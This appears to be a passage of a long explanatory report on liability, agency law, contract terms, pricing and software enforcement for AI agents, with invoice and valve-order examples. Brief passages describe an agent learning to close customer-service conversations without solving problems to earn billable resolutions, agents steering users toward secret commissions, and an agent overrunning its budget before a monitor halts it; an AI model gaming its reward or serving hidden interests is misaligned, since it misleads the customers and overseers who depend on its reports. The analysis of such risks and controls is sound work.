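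Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

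Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which is not a contract claim. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding promise of a refund. The distinction would matter to a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, because reasonable care is a defence to negligence but usually not to breach of contract. The decision does not bind other courts.

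### Is an AI agent a legal agent?

Deborah DeMott, who was the sole Reporter (in effect, the chief drafter) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. In her view, software lacks the personhood, consent and assets that the role requires, however autonomous it is. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews the article and largely agrees.

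DeMott nevertheless sees a use for one part of agency law, apparent authority. Actual authority is what a principal has permitted. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent has permission. If a shop forbids its manager to give discounts above 10% but lets customers think the manager sets prices, a customer who is promised 20% can hold the shop to it. DeMott suggests that the same idea could be a basis for liability when a company presents a "non-person tool" to the public. The customer cannot see the tool's instructions, so the company could not avoid liability by citing them.

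Mik replies that apparent authority may be redundant here, because if the agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does. Mik also doubts that the doctrine would fit the facts. It requires an outsider who perceives both a principal and someone acting for it, but a customer talking to a shopping bot on Amazon's site probably sees only Amazon. *Moffatt* supports this, since the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. The doctrine fits even less well if the agent works unseen in the background, or if the outsider is itself an AI agent.

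The redundancy objection seems right for most dealings with outsiders. Apparent authority requires the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and nobody could reasonably believe that a dealer's chatbot may sell a new car for one euro. The law of mistake can supply the same limit when the chatbot is treated as a tool. The objection about two entities is weaker where an independent agent contacts a seller and names the buyer it represents, because the seller then clearly sees the buyer as separate from the agent.

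Advocates of agency law start from the agent's discretion. Unlike a vending machine, an AI agent may choose whom to buy from and what to concede in a negotiation. Kolt therefore turns to agency law, which courts have developed for people who act for others, have wide discretion and better information than those they represent, and may not be loyal to them. *The Phantom Agent* answers the objection that software has no mind. It argues that the law uses intent to decide which acts have legal effect and who bears the risk, and has never treated it simply as a description of someone's inner state. Courts therefore infer intent from conduct, impute it from one person to another and even resort to fictions. On this view an AI system can be a "non-personal agent", whose conduct counts as that of an identifiable human principal without the system having to be a legal person.

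This answer works well for intent, but less well for duties. If an AI agent steers its user towards a shop that pays a secret commission, some company has to owe the user the duties that a human broker would. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) concedes that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with companies that influence the agent from behind the user's instructions, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) instead uses agency law to identify the problems and then looks for engineering solutions, some of which it considers arguably stronger than the law's means of disciplining a human agent.

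A legislature can also impose the duty directly. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether to confirm each contract that an agent proposes. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and obtain confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". The Act would achieve much of what the advocates want without making the AI agent a legal agent, but Parliament and Council have not yet agreed on a text.

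The premise that software is not a person could change. In July 2026 Delaware proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). Such an entity might remove DeMott's objection about personhood, but it could still be underfunded.

### What the principal is taken to know

Agency law would also bring in imputed knowledge, which means that a principal normally counts as knowing the facts its legal agent knows, if they are material to the legal agent's duties. For example, a company cannot deny knowing about a defect that a supplier reported to its purchasing manager, even if the manager told nobody.

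DeMott thinks this rule could simplify litigation over AI agents, because an outsider would not have to prove which employee had seen what. It could also expose companies to far more liability than they expect. If an agent processes thousands of documents in an afternoon, the principal might count as knowing every material fact in them, and perhaps every fact the agent could have inferred. Mik adds that the doctrine developed for knowledge in human brains. Information in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is hard to extract, and it is debatable whether software knows anything.

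A workable rule might distinguish between what an agent read during the job and what its model absorbed in training. If the agent opened a supplier's warning during the job, a log can show that it did, and it is fair to treat the company as having received the warning. The same treatment may not be fair for facts the model may have absorbed in training, since neither side could easily prove that it had absorbed them and the company never had them in a usable form.

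### Mistake when both sides are programs

A Singapore court decided *Quoine v. B2C2*, a case in which two programs traded with each other, on the question of knowledge. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, and its own program stopped posting prices. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program used a price that its programmer had set for such conditions, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform was closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it automatically bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

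Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known it. In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal rejected this. The programs were deterministic: the same input always gave the same output. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, at any point from writing the program until the contract was made, had known or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price to protect the company when market data ran short, and had not foreseen these events. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades.

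One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be reversed because any reasonable trader who learned the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. B2C2's programmer typed in the number 10, but nobody at a model's developer decides how a seller's agent will answer an order for valves. The closest equivalent to the programmer is probably the person at the seller who wrote the agent's instructions. UNCITRAL's drafters faced the same difficulty. They considered a rule that would infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, but they left the matter to judges. Mance's approach doesn't require finding a programmer, but it makes trades less certain because a court can undo them based on what a person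 would have noticed.

### The order for 1,000 valves

Suppose both companies are in a state that has enacted the whole Model Law, and they have no agreement about automated orders. Under Article 5, the order is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, it is the manufacturer's order because the manufacturer used the agent to buy valves, even though the quantity surprised it. The result then depends on Article 8.

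| Situation | Could the manufacturer reasonably have expected the order? | Should the seller have known that it was unexpected? | May the seller rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order from a new customer; 1,000 is a common quantity | No | No | Yes |
| The manufacturer has ordered 100 every month for three years | No | Probably | Probably not |
| The seller received a mandate limiting the order to 100 | No | Yes | No |
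| The manufacturer had told its agent to stock up if the price fell, and it fell | Yes | Irrelevant | Yes |

Under the first condition, a seller might argue that no mistake is ever unexpected, because anyone who uses an AI agent knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. The better reading is that a mistaken order counts as expected only if the manufacturer could have expected that order or one like it, rather than just an error of some kind. Otherwise Article 8 would protect hardly anyone who had read the product's warnings. The seller's argument would be much stronger if the agent had already inflated two earlier orders.

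In the second row, the seller has its past sales in a database, but its agent may not have looked at them. A court could find that a reasonable seller would have compared the order with the previous 36. If courts also applied imputed knowledge to AI agents, an agent that had loaded the order history would make the seller's position worse. Under the approach in *Quoine*, a clerk who notices the odd quantity the next morning is too late, because the contract already exists.

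If the manufacturer succeeds, Article 8 stops the seller from relying on the order for 1,000 valves but does not turn it into an order for 100. The rest of contract law determines whether the manufacturer must take 100 and, if the seller gave a bulk discount, at what price.

Article 8 does not settle who must prove these facts either, and most of the evidence about what the seller knew is in the seller's own records. The manufacturer can rely less on those records by sending the limit with the order, in a signed mandate that the seller's system must read before it accepts.

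## Contract terms for the result, the price and the risk

The valve dispute was hard to resolve because the two companies had no agreement about orders placed by software. A contract can settle most of these points in advance. The wholesaler in the invoice job needs a contract with the vendor that covers the quality of the work and the cost of mistakes, and another with its suppliers that covers the effect of a mistaken payment between them. Suppose the vendor charges 2 euros for every invoice its agent closes, or 6,000 euros for all 3,000.

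### The contract with the vendor

Price and penalties depend on how the contract defines the result. In the wholesaler's contract, an invoice could count as closed when the agent has paid the right supplier the right amount exactly once, or has rejected the invoice because the wholesaler owes nothing on it. The agent returns any invoice it cannot resolve, and the vendor earns nothing for it.

The acceptance test turns this definition into a procedure by specifying which records to compare (bank statements and the supplier ledger), who compares them and by when. The contract should also specify what happens if the wholesaler does nothing. Vendors like silence to count as acceptance, since otherwise a customer could put off paying indefinitely. But a duplicate payment may not be discovered until a supplier sends its quarterly statement, so the wholesaler should keep the right to claim for errors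 that the test could not have revealed.

A service level is a vendor's promise about performance over a period, such as keeping a program available 99.9% of the time, usually with a refund if the vendor falls short. An agent can be available all month and still pay the wrong people. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, therefore describes duties to detect when an agent's results drift from what the parties expected, and to pause or retrain it even if the system is still running. The guide also describes "kill-switch" rights, which let the customer suspend the agent immediately even if the vendor objects, and "retraining windows", which give the vendor a fixed time to correct a serious problem. In "shadow mode", the agent runs alongside the existing process without affecting it until the customer has validated its performance.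 The wholesaler could run the agent on last month's invoices with payments switched off and compare its proposals with what the clerks paid.

A service level for accuracy needs a numerical limit. If the contract allowed three wrong payments per thousand invoices, 40 duplicate payments in 3,000 invoices would be more than four times the limit.

The contract should also require the vendor to keep records of each agent's inputs and actions for a stated period, and to hand them over within a stated number of days. Otherwise the wholesaler would have to prove its claim with evidence that only the vendor holds.

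Warranties, indemnities and caps determine how much a failure costs the vendor. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, such as that the agent complies with current law. If the statement is untrue, the customer can claim damages but normally has to prove its loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss, such as losses from supplier claims, and often applies even if the vendor broke no other promise. Morgan Lewis notes that customers may press for warranties of legal compliance, while vendors may prefer to divide responsibility according to who controls the training data, the deployment or the final use.

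A cap limits the total the vendor can owe. Software contracts often set it at the fees for the previous twelve months, which here would be at most 6,000 euros. At an average of 67 euros per invoice, the 40 duplicates total 2,680 euros. If 35 suppliers return the money, the wholesaler loses about 335 euros plus the cost of chasing repayment, which the cap easily covers. If the agent sent the entire budget of 200,000 euros to a criminal's account, the cap would cover at most 3% of the loss. Fees for agent work are often small compared with the money the agent handles, so a buyer should compare the cap with the agent's spending limit rather than with the price.

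### The European Law Institute's draft terms

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts model rules, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that companies can copy into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is version 7 of these terms, a working draft dated 28 May that the ELI's governing bodies have not approved. The project runs until March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). The European Commission is also seeking experts to help it develop model terms for automated contracts (MLex, *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission*).

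The draft is for businesses that deal with each other through automated systems, under a framework agreement or on a platform. It would fit an agreement between the wholesaler and one of its suppliers. As under the Model Law, the party using a system bears the legal effects of what the system does, but the draft limits this to actions the party would otherwise take itself. The wholesaler would otherwise pay its suppliers itself, so the agent's payments count as the wholesaler's, even though the vendor runs the agent.

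The draft makes exceptions for an "unexpected outcome", and it offers three definitions of that term.

Option A covers any action outside the parameters or purposes that the contract allows. If the contract lets the agent pay "invoices that are due", a second payment of the same debt is clearly unexpected. If it lets the agent "pay invoices", the supplier can argue that the contract allowed the second payment.

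Option B covers an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected in the specific instance, given the nature of the system and its purposes. The supplier might reply that everyone who runs an accounts department expects a few duplicates. The words "specific instance" favour the wholesaler, because they refer to this payment and not to the general error rate. They help the wholesaler less if it had already paid the same supplier twice in March and April.

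Option C covers any action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract. If the wholesaler had set its mandate's limit on payments against an order as a parameter, a payment above that limit would be unexpected. The limit would not catch a duplicate paired with the wrong order. The wholesaler could rely only on the objective in that case, so it should record "pay only what is owed" as an objective as well as setting the numerical limits. A supplier cannot see these settings, so the draft requires each party to match its settings to the contract and to warrant that it has done so.

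Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner then offer four options for who bears an unexpected outcome. Suppose the wholesaler discovers a duplicate three weeks after paying it.

| Option | Rule | Effect on a duplicate found after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user is not bound by an unexpected outcome | The wholesaler is not bound |
| B | The user objects promptly, and the two parties review the action and may agree to release the user | The wholesaler is bound unless the supplier agrees |
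| C | The user is not bound but must give prompt notice; it may also choose to accept the action | The wholesaler is probably not bound, but the rule attaches no consequence to late notice |
| D | The user is not bound if it gives prompt notice | The wholesaler is bound if three weeks is too late |

Option B gives the wholesaler little protection against the five suppliers who are unwilling to return the money, because they could refuse to release it. The other 35 are willing to return it and would agree to its release. Option D is the clearest of the other options for both sides, but only once the parties have replaced "promptly" with a number of days and decided whether that period starts at the payment or at its discovery. For duplicate payments, starting at discovery is fairer to the payer, and a final limit of perhaps six months would let suppliers close their books.

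These options matter more for orders than for payments. The supplier still holds the money whichever option applies, and many legal systems let a payer recover money paid by mistake even without such a term. For an order of 1,000 valves, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the buyer is bound.

The draft also covers which systems the parties may use. They can list approved systems, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or permit any suitable system. A list is the easiest to check, but a vendor that replaces the model behind its agent could suddenly make the agent ineligible. Functional requirements still apply after such a change, but somebody has to test whether the new version meets them. If a party uses an ineligible system, the contract can leave the consequences to general law, treat the use as a breach, or bind the party to everything the system does and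 require it to indemnify the other side. In that last case, the parties can also agree that the party using the system cannot argue in its defence that the outcome was unexpected. Such terms give the wholesaler a strong reason to require the vendor to announce model changes in advance.

None of this binds the vendor, which is not a party to the agreement with the supplier. The wholesaler could copy a definition of unexpected outcome into its contract with the vendor, but if the vendor were liable only for unexpected outcomes, it could call a familiar mistake expected and leave the wholesaler with the cost. A simpler rule would make the vendor responsible for every wrong payment except those caused by the wholesaler's own data.

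### Paying by time, by use or by result

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, uses all three methods. According to its *Agentforce Pricing*, a customer can pay by time, at $125 per user per month for unmetered use by employees. It can pay by use, at $2 per conversation or $500 per 100,000 credits. Looking up an order's status takes two actions, which use 40 credits, or 20 cents. A customer can also pay by result, at $2 for each case that Salesforce's Help Agent resolves.

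A flat monthly fee is predictable, but the customer pays it even if the agent does little, and the vendor earns no more for doing better work. With usage-based pricing, the customer also pays for failed attempts. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents*, Yaron Schneider adds that the customer may not be able to predict the bill, because the software around an agent automatically determines how often to retry a step or call a tool. In the invoice job, a payment agent that repeated a slow transfer could have caused both a duplicate payment and a usage charge for the repeat.

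Pricing by result moves these risks to the vendor. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom charged $0.99 for each case its customer-service agent Fin resolved, when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Intercom's chief executive says Fin later became profitable. The paper also cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products priced by result, up from 18% six months earlier. HubSpot announced that it switched two of its agents to this pricing in April 2026, charging $0.50 per resolved conversation and $1 per recommended sales lead. OpenAI has begun to offer it to some major customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

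The vendors' promises sound alike, but their definitions of a resolved case differ, above all in how they treat a customer who stops replying.

Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves and does not ask for more help within 24 hours. Intercom acknowledges on its help page that this includes a frustrated customer who gives up. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the case to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. Under the fuller terms in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom still charges for a resolution if a customer asks for a person, but Fin is set to collect some information first and the customer gives up at that point.

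For a Help Agent case to count as resolved, Salesforce requires at least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback. The case must also end either without the customer asking for a person or with positive feedback. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, asked a Salesforce executive whether a case counts as resolved if the customer closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor. The executive answered that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves. The company bills the case after two hours of messaging or ten minutes on a voice call. In its launch announcement, Salesforce had promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but the billing rule prevents the charge only if the customer says they are unhappy.

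Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the agent handled the request satisfactorily, Zendesk calls this a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise, it records a "contained resolution" and does not charge.

| Vendor | Price per resolved case | If the customer stops replying | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Resolved after 24 hours; no charge if the customer returns to the conversation | Fixed rules |
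| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Resolved after two hours (messages) or ten minutes (voice) | Fixed rules |
| Zendesk | Deducted from the account's allowance | Checked by a language model after 72 hours | Zendesk's language model |

Atlassian, which makes software for managing work, also uses a language model to judge resolutions, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*. Unlike a timer, such a model can catch a wrong answer that the customer never replied to. But it evaluates only the conversation, so it cannot detect whether a promised refund arrived.

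Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, calls this arrangement a referee on the payroll, because whoever certifies the result gets paid for certifying it. The criticism also applies when a language model is the judge, since the vendor chooses the model and writes its instructions. Zendesk's model can at least classify a result as unbilled. Buyers can check some of the work. Intercom lets customers look up each conversation it charged for, and Salesforce offers full transcripts in a dispute. Those transcripts can show whether Salesforce applied its rule correctly, but if the rule counts a closed tab as success, the buyer has little to dispute.

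The start-up Sierra agrees the criteria for each outcome with the customer in advance. Sierra states in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that it usually charges nothing for an unresolved case and offers a mixture of pricing methods where results are a poor fit, such as for an agent that only greets and routes callers. In *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, Morgan asks what should happen when an agent completes 90% of a task and then passes it to a person. If the vendor earns nothing, it has a reason to make people hard to reach. Intercom has partly dealt with this by charging the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the customer designed to end in a hand-over.

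For sales work, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it finds that the prospect does not. Intercom therefore has an incentive for Fin to judge generously, because it earns about ten times as much when a prospect qualifies. The buyer sets the criteria, but this protects the buyer only if they are precise. "Has more than 50 employees", for example, leaves much less room for generous judgement than "seems seriously interested".

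### Which measurements should affect pay

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) is the classic analysis of contracts in which the customer can see the result but not how carefully the vendor worked. Luck also affects the result. If the customer could observe everything, it could penalise careless work directly. Since it usually can't, it has to tie pay to imperfect measurements. This exposes the vendor to bad luck, and a vendor who dislikes risk will charge more to bear it.

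Let x be the result, y another measurement and a the vendor's effort. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing that result and that measurement when the vendor makes that effort, and fₐ the rate at which this probability changes as effort increases. If the customer itself is indifferent to risk, the best payment s(x, y) satisfies

1 / u′(s) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, y; a) / f(x, y; a)

Here u′(s) is the value of one more euro to the vendor, which falls as the vendor's pay rises. The constant λ is set so that the vendor will accept the contract, and μ reflects how hard it is to induce effort. Pay should therefore be higher for results that become more likely with greater effort. If the ratio on the right does not change with y once x is known, y adds no information about effort and should not affect pay.

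For example, if suppliers receive their money late, a record of an outage at the bank helps to separate bad luck from poor work, so the contract should take it into account. The wholesaler's sales that month don't show how carefully the vendor handled its invoices, so linking the vendor's pay to sales would only add risk.

By this criterion, the billing rules for customer service leave out useful information. Intercom cancels a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a customer who phones the next day or starts a new conversation gives much the same evidence that the answer failed. The company that bought the agent can see those calls, along with its refunds and cancelled accounts, even if the vendor can't. It would be reasonable to cancel the charge if the customer raises the same problem again within, say, 30 days.

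Harris and Raviv (1979) found an exception: monitoring effort brings no gain if the person doing the work is indifferent to risk. The customer can then make that person bear the whole result, good or bad. A large vendor with thousands of customers may come close to this, because one bad month with one customer hardly matters to it. But the vendor must be able to lose the full amount, which a cap on liability prevents. The customer must also be able to see the result, since work that produced a duplicate payment looks successful if nobody notices the error.

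Much agent work also has several goals, and a contract measures only some of them. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his move from narrow models of pay for performance to broader ones in which employees have many tasks. The central result, from a 1991 paper by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, is that when someone divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a higher reward for that task draws effort away from the other. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on test scores may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

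A vendor paid per resolved case has a reason to do whatever makes customers stop writing, whether that is giving correct answers, delaying replies or hiding the telephone number. The buyer could add other measures, such as a customer survey a week later, or make pay depend less on the number of resolved cases. It might pay half the price as a flat fee and hold back part of the rest until the survey results arrive.

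### How incentives reach the software

Pay and penalties influence the vendor, not the software. The vendor can use a more capable model, add a search for earlier payments or send doubtful cases to a person. A penalty works only if it makes one of these changes cheaper for the vendor than changing nothing.

In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, an employee decides each day where to spend their effort, whereas a vendor makes that choice for all its customers in advance, when it designs the agent. If the vendor trains the agent to maximise billable resolutions, the agent may learn to end conversations without solving problems, even though nobody at the company intended it. Writing "you will lose 50 euros for each mistake" into the agent's instructions might change its behaviour, but only through the wording, so the vendor would have to test it like any other instruction.

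### How large a deduction has to be

Suppose some of the 3,000 invoices are hard, for example because the order number is missing. Handling a hard invoice carefully costs the vendor 5 euros in computing and human review and never causes an error. Handling it carelessly costs 0.20 euros and always causes an error. The vendor earns 2 euros for closing the invoice either way. The wholesaler finds each error with probability q and then deducts D euros from the bill.

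Careful handling earns the vendor 2 − 5 = −3 euros. Careless handling earns 2 − 0.20 − qD = 1.80 − qD on average. If the vendor has to close the invoice, care is the better choice when

qD > 4.80

The deduction must exceed 4.80 euros if the wholesaler finds every error, 9.60 euros if it finds half, and 48 euros if it finds one in ten (q = 0.1). Under "pay only when it works", the vendor would refund the 2-euro fee, which would reduce its expected profit from carelessness by only 20 cents.

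Even with a sufficient deduction, the vendor loses 3 euros on each hard invoice it handles carefully. If each easy invoice costs 0.20 euros and yields a profit of 1.80, careful work on the whole job is profitable only while fewer than 37.5% of the invoices, or 1,125, are hard. The contract described above also lets the vendor return an invoice without payment, which is better than losing 3 euros. The vendor would therefore never handle a hard invoice carefully, and once qD exceeds 1.80, it would return every hard invoice.

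The wholesaler might accept that, since a clerk can handle the returned invoices. If it wants the agent to process them, it has to pay more than 5 euros for each hard invoice while keeping the expected deduction above 4.80 euros. It also needs an objective test of what counts as hard, such as a missing order number, because a vendor that applied the label itself would label too many invoices as hard.

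Careful handling reduces errors but does not eliminate them. If careless handling causes an error with probability r and careful handling with probability e, the condition becomes q(r − e)D > 4.80. With r = 0.5, e = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the deduction has to exceed 120 euros. A careful vendor would then lose about 1.20 euros per hard invoice to deductions for honest mistakes, and it would add this to its price. Better checking is therefore often preferable to a larger deduction, because it raises q for careless work and lets the wholesaler deduct less.

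The law also limits large deductions. English courts, for instance, do not enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. If seven in eight suppliers return a duplicate payment, the wholesaler loses an average of about 8 euros per duplicate, plus the cost of recovering the money. A deduction of 48 euros is almost six times that. The wholesaler can reply that it finds only a tenth of the errors. It would be sensible to put that reasoning in the contract, along with the estimate of q.

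A cap on liability can remove the vendor's incentive to be careful. In the simple case, the vendor has to close every invoice, careless handling always causes an error and q is 0.1. With a deduction of 50 euros and a cap of 6,000, the vendor pays nothing more after 120 discovered errors. With 1,000 hard invoices, carelessness saves the vendor 4,800 euros and costs it about 5,000 in deductions, so care is still worthwhile. With 1,500, carelessness saves 7,200 euros and costs at most 6,000. Carelessness becomes cheaper than care above 1,250 hard invoices, when the vendor is already losing money on careful work. To prevent this, the wholesaler could exclude deductions from the cap or include a right to stop the job once errors pass a certain number.

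### Reputation

A vendor may also take care because it wants more business. If each discovered error costs it R euros in future profit, the condition for care in the simple case becomes q(D + R) > 4.80. With q = 0.1 and R = 30, the deduction D has to exceed only 18 euros. Reputation can therefore replace part of a penalty, which is useful when a cap or a court limits the deduction. Like the deduction, it has no effect when nobody finds the error. It also depends on other customers hearing about discovered errors, which a confidentiality clause may prevent.

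Published success rates are a poor guide to a vendor's reputation because the vendor often defines success. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. A buyer cannot compare this with another vendor's rate unless both vendors use the same rule for counting customers who never say whether their problem was solved.

A rate can rise without any improvement in the work. In May 2026, Zendesk began counting contained resolutions in its automated resolution rate, which had previously included only verified ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 conversations end in verified resolutions and 150 in contained ones. The rate would rise from 50% to 65%. In *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), Zendesk told customers to expect an increase, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. But a service level that promised "an automated resolution rate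 of at least 60%" would have become easier to meet, so a contract should fix the formula as well as the target.

Vendors can manipulate ratings in other ways. A vendor allowed to return hard invoices can achieve an excellent record by accepting only easy ones. A dishonest vendor could do hundreds of small jobs well and then cheat on a large one, or have agents it secretly controls hire and praise one another. After a bad year, it could relaunch the same agent under a new name. Even an honest record may be out of date, because the vendor may have earned it with a model it has since replaced.

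A buyer can make most of these tricks harder by attaching ratings to the company that signs the contract rather than to the agent's name, and by giving more weight to large jobs and to customers with proof of payment. It should also ask what share of the work the vendor returned. For the invoice job, a reference from another wholesaler that had checked the vendor's payments against its own bank statements would be worth more than a high average score.

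## Contracts enforced by software

Deductions, indemnities and damages apply only after the harm, and a cap on liability may leave most of a loss uncovered. If an agent emails a traveller's passport to a stranger, a court can award money but cannot undo the disclosure. Software can stop some harmful actions before they happen. The mandates and gateways described earlier block actions that exceed a principal's limits. Several recent proposals extend this approach to agreements between two parties, using a program that enforces the limits and controls when the fee is paid.

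### Budgets for agents and sub-agents

In late 2025, two of the four agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use this case to argue for contracts that limit how much an agent may consume. They define a contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I specifies the input the agent accepts, O specifies the output it must deliver, and S lists the tools and skills it may use. R sets a budget for each resource, such as web searches, dollars or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). T sets a start time and a duration. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation.

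Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the combined weight of the criteria met reaches a threshold. If "pay no supplier twice" had a weight of 0.2 in the invoice job and the threshold was 0.8, the job could count as fulfilled despite 40 duplicate payments. An essential criterion therefore needs a weight so large that the others cannot reach the threshold without it.

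When an agent passes work to others, a conservation rule applies to every resource:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Here cⱼ is the amount that agent j consumes and B is the total budget. An agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give three sub-agents 30,000 each. If one of them finishes after using 20,000, the unused 10,000 return to a shared pool. The same rule would stop two paying agents in the invoice job from jointly overspending the wholesaler's budget.

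A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent if it has exceeded its budget. The monitor cannot prevent a single model call from exceeding the budget, because it receives the token count only when the call returns. Payments are easier to control, since a program can check the amount before sending the money.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two older Google models.

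| Task | With a contract | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems; one agent writes code and another tests it | 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds | No token limit, at most six rounds | 90% fewer tokens, with 525 times lower variance; 52.9% solved against 60.0% |
| 50 research topics; three agents in sequence | A shared budget and limits on each tool | No limits | No allocation exceeded the shared budget |
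| 24 urgent public messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | Neither | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three modes with different time limits and amounts of reasoning | None without a contract | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |

On the programming problems, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, so far below the 50,000-token limit that the limit can rarely have stopped a run. The agents under contract also had fewer rounds and could see their remaining budget, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The number of calls to the model fell by only half, so the average call must also have used far fewer tokens. The drop in variance matters more for the $47,000 problem, because very expensive runs largely disappeared. The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant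 (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

Both modes tested on the logic puzzles ran under a contract, so the rise from 70% to 86% does not show that contracts improve results. The faster mode allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, while the slower one allowed 90 seconds and a moderate amount. Timeouts fell by the same 16 percentage points, from 26% to 10%, so the longer time limit may explain the gain just as well as the extra reasoning.

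The research experiment's finding of no violations refers only to the budgets that the agents received, not to the tokens they used. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

Software-enforced contracts limit how much an agent consumes and which tools it may use. An agent could stay within these limits and still pay the wrong supplier.

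### A proof before every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose checking what each action would do. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent then works inside a program called the Airlock, where it can act on the outside world only through the tools that the contract provides. Each time it uses a tool, it must submit a proof that the action complies with the contract. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of a mathematical argument. The agent must find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy.

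The running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency whose agent must arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Clauses, which must hold at every moment | Spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros; the passport goes only to the designated consulate; every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
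| Custody | The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros, which is separate from the travel budget |
| Expert | An AI model with a fixed prompt rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | The Airlock pays the 300 euros to the agency |
| Refund | The Airlock returns the 300 euros to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

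The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. It uses a model of each tool, which lists every state that a call could lead to, including failures, half-finished operations and changes that other people make in the meantime. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in state s, could lead to state s′, and let C(s′) mean that all the clauses hold in s′. The agent has to prove that

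- at least one s′ exists for which D(i, s, s′) is true; and
- C(s′) is true for every such s′.

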